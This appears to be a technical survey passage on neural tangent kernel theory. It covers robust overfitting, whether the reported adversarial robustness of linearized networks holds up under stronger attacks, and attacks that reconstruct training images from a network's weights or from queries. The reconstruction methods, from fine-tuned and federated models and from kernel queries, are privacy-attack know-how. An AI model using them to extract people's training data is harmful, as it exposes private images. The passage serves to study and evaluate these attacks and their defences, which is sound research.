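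Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, worked out what adversarial training does to an infinitely wide network, whose kernel never changes. With squared error, the average prediction after time t is

f_t(x) = K_xS K_SS⁻¹ (I − e^(−K_SS Ξ(t))) y_S

In ordinary training, Ξ(t) is the time t multiplied by the identity matrix. In adversarial training, it is a diagonal matrix whose entries act as a separate training time for each image, and an entry grows faster when the attack on its image is stronger. The model therefore fits some images sooner than it otherwise would. But if training goes on forever, every diagonal entry goes to infinity, the exponential term vanishes, and the formula becomes the same kernel regression that ordinary training reaches. Fu and Wang use this to explain robust overfitting, the tendency of networks to lose robustness on test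 images late in adversarial training. They assume small changes to the images and replace the strict limit ε with a rate that controls the attack's strength.

In theory, adversarial training with a frozen kernel should eventually give the same model as training on clean images. The former reached 76.15% and the latter only 41.41%, but this doesn't contradict the theory, which describes the limit of infinitely long training, because Loo and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs. If the theory also applies to kernels learned by finite networks, the advantage of adversarial training should shrink with longer training.

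Fu and Wang also developed a method that chooses the clock settings directly. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reached about 27% to 31% robust accuracy, compared with 5% to 24% for plain regression with the same kernels. Adversarial training over the ResNet-18's initial kernel did worse, at 6.27%. The high scores in the table all come from kernels already trained on the data.

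In a smaller experiment, Tsilivis and Kempe started ordinary adversarial training, linearized the network partway through, and continued with adversarial images. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with full training. The closest match to this setup in the table is adversarial training over the adversarial kernel, which improved on clean training by only two points. Neither result helps explain the jump over the ordinary kernel.

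### How far to trust the 76% figure

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real value, because an image counts as correctly classified if the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. A weak attack can therefore make a fragile model look robust. PGD is particularly likely to fail where the gradient is close to zero or points away from the most damaging change.

Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed to fool fully trained networks and is unproven against linearized and centered ones. A network with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), illustrates a specific reason for concern. If its kernel is frozen at w = (1, −1) and centered training then raises both weights by 1, the centered model outputs x₁ + x₂ wherever x₁ is greater than x₂, and zero everywhere else. At (0.51, 0.50), its output is 1.01.

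An attacker who wants to lower this output, and may change each coordinate by 0.01, would follow the gradient. The gradient is (1, 1), so the attacker lowers both coordinates and reaches (0.50, 0.49), where the output is still 0.99. Moving to (0.50, 0.51) instead would have brought the output to zero, but the gradient does not reflect this sudden drop. Full training to the same weights, (2, 0), would give a network without this jump. A standard ResNet-18 contains many ReLU units, so its linearized version could have many of these jumps, although nobody has shown that they affected the reported accuracies.

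PGD missing adversarial examples could explain two of the team's results. When they unfroze the kernel with the low learning rate, it moved by a kernel distance of only 0.014, a tenth of the change in the toy example, yet robust accuracy fell by 17 points and clean accuracy hardly changed. A small change in the features might have caused the drop, but so might an attack that works better on the actual network than on its linear approximation. They also found that adversarial examples made for centered networks rarely fooled fully trained ones. Loo and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model use different features, but an attack that produces poor examples on centered networks would have the same effect.

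AutoAttack, the usual standard, is a stronger test that combines four attacks, including a random search that needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robustness of most was over 10 percentage points too high. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Models without adversarial training do much worse, and in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to less than 10% accuracy. The 41.41% for a model that never saw an adversarial image is therefore especially doubtful.

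No one appears to have published a later test of the centered networks with AutoAttack or with an attack adapted to linearized models. The 76.15% figure measures their robustness to only one attack, and their true robustness could be much lower.

Another weakness of the comparison with full adversarial training is its low baseline. A larger network in *Catastrophic Overfitting* reached 62.12% at 4/255 under AutoAttack, about ten points above the 51.77% that Loo and colleagues measured for full adversarial training under PGD, an easier attack. They say they did not tune their training settings or study more advanced defences. Some of the apparent gain from freezing the kernel may disappear against a better baseline.

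Published CIFAR-10 results usually use the harder limit of 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled AutoAttack results for 98 models at that limit, which averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. The best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. That is close to the 76.15% from 2022, but against a stronger attack that could change each colour value by twice as much.

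## When can training images be recovered from a network's weights?

Freezing a network's kernel appeared to make classifiers more robust to adversarial examples. In their third paper, Loo and colleagues found that it also makes the training images easier to recover.

### Recovery from the final weights alone

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered many of a classifier's training images from its final weights alone. Their attack builds on a theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

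Suppose such a network learns to separate two classes, labelled 1 and −1, under the logistic loss. Once it classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction settles. In the limit, the weights satisfy, up to scale,

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

No λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ can be positive only for images on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that satisfy the equation. Each weight gives one equation and each pixel value adds roughly one unknown, so a large network can give more equations than unknowns. Images off the margin contribute nothing to the sum, so the attack cannot recover them.

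Haim and colleagues trained networks on 500 images, either to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones or to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The best reconstructions were slightly noisy but closely resembled training images. But the team ran the search 100 times with different settings and picked the best results by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. The attack worked much better when the first layer had very small starting weights.

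Loo and colleagues could not reproduce these results reliably without careful tuning, and they judged more than 70% of the reconstructions poor. They also doubted that the networks came close to the theoretical limit. When they ran the attack, the squared length of the weight vector rose only from about 333 to 377 during training, so the random starting weights still made up much of the final ones.

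### Training as a sum of gradients

The attacker in Loo and colleagues' work also knows the starting weights, or at least those of an earlier version of the network, and uses the difference Δθ between the two sets of weights. This rules out most networks trained from scratch, because their owners rarely publish the starting weights. But anyone who fine-tunes a public model and releases the result has made both sets available. Participants in federated learning train a model jointly and receive regular updates of it, so they also see successive versions.

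With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = η Σ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) ∇f_t(xᵢ)

Each image pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to the network's current error on it. If the kernel is fixed, the gradients keep their starting values, and adding up all the pushes gives

Δθ = Σ αᵢ ∇f₀(xᵢ), where αᵢ = η ∫ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) dt

The number αᵢ is the image's dual weight, which is the learning rate times the error on that image summed over training. Once training is complete, the dual weights are K_TT⁻¹(y_T − f₀(T)), where T is the training set. These are the weights that kernel regression would give the same images.

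To recover the images, the attacker looks for candidates x̂ⱼ and dual weights α̂ⱼ that minimise the reconstruction loss:

L = ‖Δθ − Σ α̂ⱼ ∇f(x̂ⱼ)‖²

The attacker doesn't need to know the number of training images, only to use at least that many candidates.

Haim and colleagues' equation holds only in the limit of infinite training, but Δθ is a sum of this form throughout training, with dual weights that depend on when training stops. In Loo and colleagues' experiments, stopping early generally improved the reconstructions. They suggest this is because the kernel has had less time to change and the images have contributed more equally. After a single step, Δθ is a multiple of the gradient of the loss, and the method becomes gradient leakage, an older attack that recovers data from shared gradients.

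### Why the attack needs a rich kernel

A small loss doesn't always mean the attacker has found the right images. For example, the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the input x as its gradient with respect to the weights. If both weights start at zero, training on the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the label 1, changes the weights by (1, 1), and both dual weights are 1. Training on the single point (1, 1)/√2 with the label √2 produces the same change, with a dual weight of √2, so an attacker who sees only the change cannot tell which dataset produced it.

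Adding a third feature, x₁², with its own weight makes the two datasets distinguishable. The two original points, with dual weights of 1, now change the weights by (1, 1, 1). The single point still needs a dual weight of √2 to match the first two numbers, but it then changes the third weight by √2 × ½, or about 0.71. Other pairs of datasets might still produce identical changes, and a kernel needs infinitely many features to separate every pair.

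Loo and colleagues' first theorem says that the infinite-width NTK is rich enough. If the training images and candidates all have length one, every training image has a nonzero dual weight, and the loss goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, then the candidates converge to the entire training set. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace Δθ by the sum over training images. The loss becomes the squared distance between two weighted sums of gradients, which one can write using kernel values alone: α_Tᵀ K_TT α_T − 2 α_Tᵀ K_TR α_R + α_Rᵀ K_RR α_R. Here R is the set of candidates.
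2. Let the width grow. The kernels before and after training both approach the same fixed NTK.
3. Treat each dataset as a collection of weights placed at points on the sphere. The loss is now the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two such collections. The NTK is universal on the sphere, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function there, and for a universal kernel this distance is zero only if the two collections are identical.

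An image with a dual weight of zero can't be recovered because it has no effect on the network's final weights. This happens only if a network trained on the other images would already predict its label exactly, which is almost impossible with real data.

The theorem assumes that the attacker reaches zero loss, but the search for the images is hard and can get stuck before then. No one can run the infinite-width version as an attack either, because computing its kernel values requires the training images. The evidence for real networks has to come from experiments.

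### Recovery from finite networks

Loo and colleagues used the same two tasks as Haim and colleagues, with training sets of 20 to 500 images and fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units each. They generated twice as many candidates as there were training images, then paired each training image with a candidate, starting with the closest pairs.

At a width of 4,096, the reconstructions shown look the same as the originals apart from slight noise. The number of recoverable images rose almost steadily with width, and smaller training sets were easier to recover. With 200 MNIST images and a width of 1,024, quality dropped sharply after about the 80th image.

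Having fewer equations than unknowns can explain only some of the failures. A CIFAR-10 network of width 256 has about 850,000 weights, fewer than the 1.54 million unknowns for 500 images and their dual weights. But the MNIST network of width 1,024 has about 1.85 million weights, nearly twelve times the 157,000 unknowns for 200 images, and the attack still missed more than half of them.

The other likely cause is that the kernel changes during training. Average reconstruction error was strongly correlated with the kernel distance between the start and end of training. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since narrower networks and larger datasets also had larger kernel distances. Linearized training is a better test because it freezes the kernel without changing the width or dataset, and it improved reconstructions. Training on all ten classes also produced smaller kernel distances and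 better reconstructions than training on two.

These networks all stayed fairly close to a fixed kernel. The largest distances were about 0.03 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.14 for the toy network in the introduction. The attack worked less well on deeper convolutional networks and higher-resolution images.

Compared with Haim and colleagues' two best published sets of reconstructions, at a network width of about 1,000, the new attack did better on MNIST for roughly the first 50 images, after which both did poorly. It did worse on CIFAR-10. Each attack had an advantage, because Haim and colleagues had tuned theirs using the real images, while Loo and colleagues used the same settings throughout but had the starting weights.

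Fine-tuning is the most realistic case. Loo and colleagues took ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned them on one image for each of 200 bird species, two for each CIFAR-100 class or five for each CIFAR-10 class. The attack recovered some of these images, but with limited quality. This shows that fine-tuned models can leak training images, but not that an attacker could routinely extract clear photographs from them.

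### Why unusual images leak first

The dual weights also help explain which images are at risk of being recovered. An image with a larger dual weight accounts for more of Δθ, so leaving it out raises the reconstruction loss more. If an image's dual weight is tiny, its contribution to Δθ could be mistaken for noise. The dual weight adds up an image's error over training, so it is largest for images that the network is slow to fit.

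For example, suppose two images have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves. If both have the label 1, their dual weights are about 0.53 each. If one has the label −1 instead, they are 10 and −10, because fitting different labels to two similar images requires a much larger change to the network. A mislabelled or untypical image is therefore easier to recover than one that resembles many others of its class.

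In Loo and colleagues' experiments, images with larger dual weights tended to have lower reconstruction error. The correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.75 across eight combinations of task, network width and dataset size, so the dual weight is a useful but far from complete predictor of reconstruction error.

Removing the exposed images does not protect the rest. Loo and colleagues trained a network on 900 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct, trained again, and repeated the process. Each time, other images became easy to reconstruct, an effect researchers call the privacy onion. Reconstructions improved as the dataset shrank, even though the team narrowed the networks at each step to compensate for smaller datasets being easier to recover. Removing the most easily reconstructed images hurt test accuracy less than removing random ones, as long as the classes stayed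 balanced.

### Reconstruction as distillation

In the linear example, training on the single point (1, 1)/√2 gives the same model as training on the original two points. That makes it a perfect distilled set, even though it was a wrong answer for an attacker. Loo and colleagues' second theorem generalises this by showing that, in the infinite-width limit, searching for fewer images than the network trained on is a form of dataset distillation.

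To see why, write e = y_T − K_TR α_R for the errors on the real images of a kernel regression trained on the candidates. Substituting α_T = K_TT⁻¹ y_T into the kernel form of the loss and completing the square gives

L = eᵀ K_TT⁻¹ e + α_Rᵀ (K_RR − K_RT K_TT⁻¹ K_TR) α_R

KIP minimises eᵀe, which uses the same errors but omits the matrix K_TT⁻¹ between them. The second term measures the part of the candidates' effect on the weights that no combination of real images could produce. Both terms are zero for the point (1, 1)/√2 in the linear model. With a richer kernel, a few images usually can't reproduce the change in the weights exactly, so the search looks for the closest match.

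Loo and colleagues called this loss Recon-KIP (RKIP) and used it to distill 500 images into 20. They also tried a version, RKIP-finite, that reconstructs 20 images from the weights of a network trained on all 500. The table gives average test accuracy over seven runs for full training of networks of width 4,096 and for regression with the infinite-width kernel.

| Training images | MNIST, finite network | MNIST, infinite width | CIFAR-10, finite network | CIFAR-10, infinite width |
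|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 92.85% | 93.18% | 75.06% | 75.42% |
| 20 from KIP | 57.42% | 91.53% | 35.26% | 70.98% |
| 20 from RKIP | 89.61% | 91.44% | 72.23% | 74.66% |
| 20 from RKIP-finite | 88.45% | 87.31% | 71.96% | 62.05% |
| 20 random real images | 73.52% | 74.12% | 70.36% | 70.77% |

On MNIST, RKIP kept nearly all its accuracy when it moved from the infinite-width kernel to a finite network, while KIP's fell almost to chance. But on CIFAR-10, RKIP beat random real images by less than two points on finite networks, and its results varied by 3.6 points between runs.

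Loo and colleagues suspect that the second term helps RKIP transfer. KIP images only have to give the right predictions under one kernel, whereas the extra term keeps RKIP images similar to the training data, as measured by the NTK. But this could weaken privacy, since RKIP sometimes reproduced actual training images and KIP did not. RKIP is also impractical for large datasets, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training image.

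### The claim that distillation is a defence

Loo and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2023 under the title *Dataset Distillation Fixes Dataset Reconstruction Attacks*. In the abstract, they presented the link between distillation and reconstruction attacks as a way to design defences. They changed the title and dropped this claim from the abstract when they revised the paper in November 2023. In the background section of the version published in 2024, they still write that distillation can defend against the attack, but they include no experiment that tests this.

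Training a network only on a distilled set could give the original images some protection, because even a perfect reconstruction attack would recover the distilled images instead. But a distilled set can contain real images, as RKIP's occasional copies show. Even without copies, an attacker may learn about the original data from the distilled set, as Chen and colleagues did with published ones. The change of title was justified because the theorem shows that reconstruction and distillation are related, not that one prevents the other.

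*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on reconstruction error for two-layer networks under several defences. It proposes comparing defences that reduce accuracy by a similar amount, each against the strongest known attack. It also introduces a stronger attack that changes some earlier estimates of how well defences work.

### Recovery by queries and from networks of limited width

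Keeping the weights secret doesn't protect a kernel method's training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows which kernel the model uses but sees only its outputs. Since the model's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, the attacker looks for points and weights that reproduce the model's outputs on many test inputs.

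Barzilai and colleagues proved that more than n(d + 2) random queries are enough, where n is the number of candidates and d is the number of values in each input. There must be at least as many candidates as training points. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 1.54 million queries. The theorem covers kernels that give an invertible matrix for any set of distinct points, so it does not apply to the linear model above. Like Loo and colleagues' theorem, it assumes that the search finds the best solution.

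The attack recovered recognisable faces from a model trained on 500 CelebA photographs, and also worked on CIFAR-10 with several kernels, including the NTK. Adding a ridge made little difference. The result applies to exact kernel models, so an ordinary finite network is at risk from this method only to the extent that it behaves like a kernel model.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) extended Loo and colleagues' proof to networks of finite width. It studied random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer learns, so the kernel doesn't change during training. If the model is wide enough, with high probability every training point has a reconstruction that is closer to it than any two training points are to each other.

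The width this requires grows with the fourth power of a ratio, which is the total size of the real and reconstructed dual weights divided by a lower limit on the size of the real ones. With 500 images and equal dual weights, that factor alone is 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The guarantee also covers only bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It improves on a theorem about infinite width, but it doesn't explain why attacks succeed on networks with only a few thousand units per layer.

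Tansley and colleagues also developed a practical attack for networks in which every layer learns and the kernel can change. The gradient for each unit in the first layer is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent can move that layer's weights only in directions that the training images span, however much the kernel changes. If the images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the change in the first layer's weights reveals it, and the attacker can search within it using only the last layer's weights. On synthetic data and CIFAR-10, this worked better than searching the whole space. Using only the last layer also gave strong results in deeper networks, where Loo and colleagues' attack had performed poorly.
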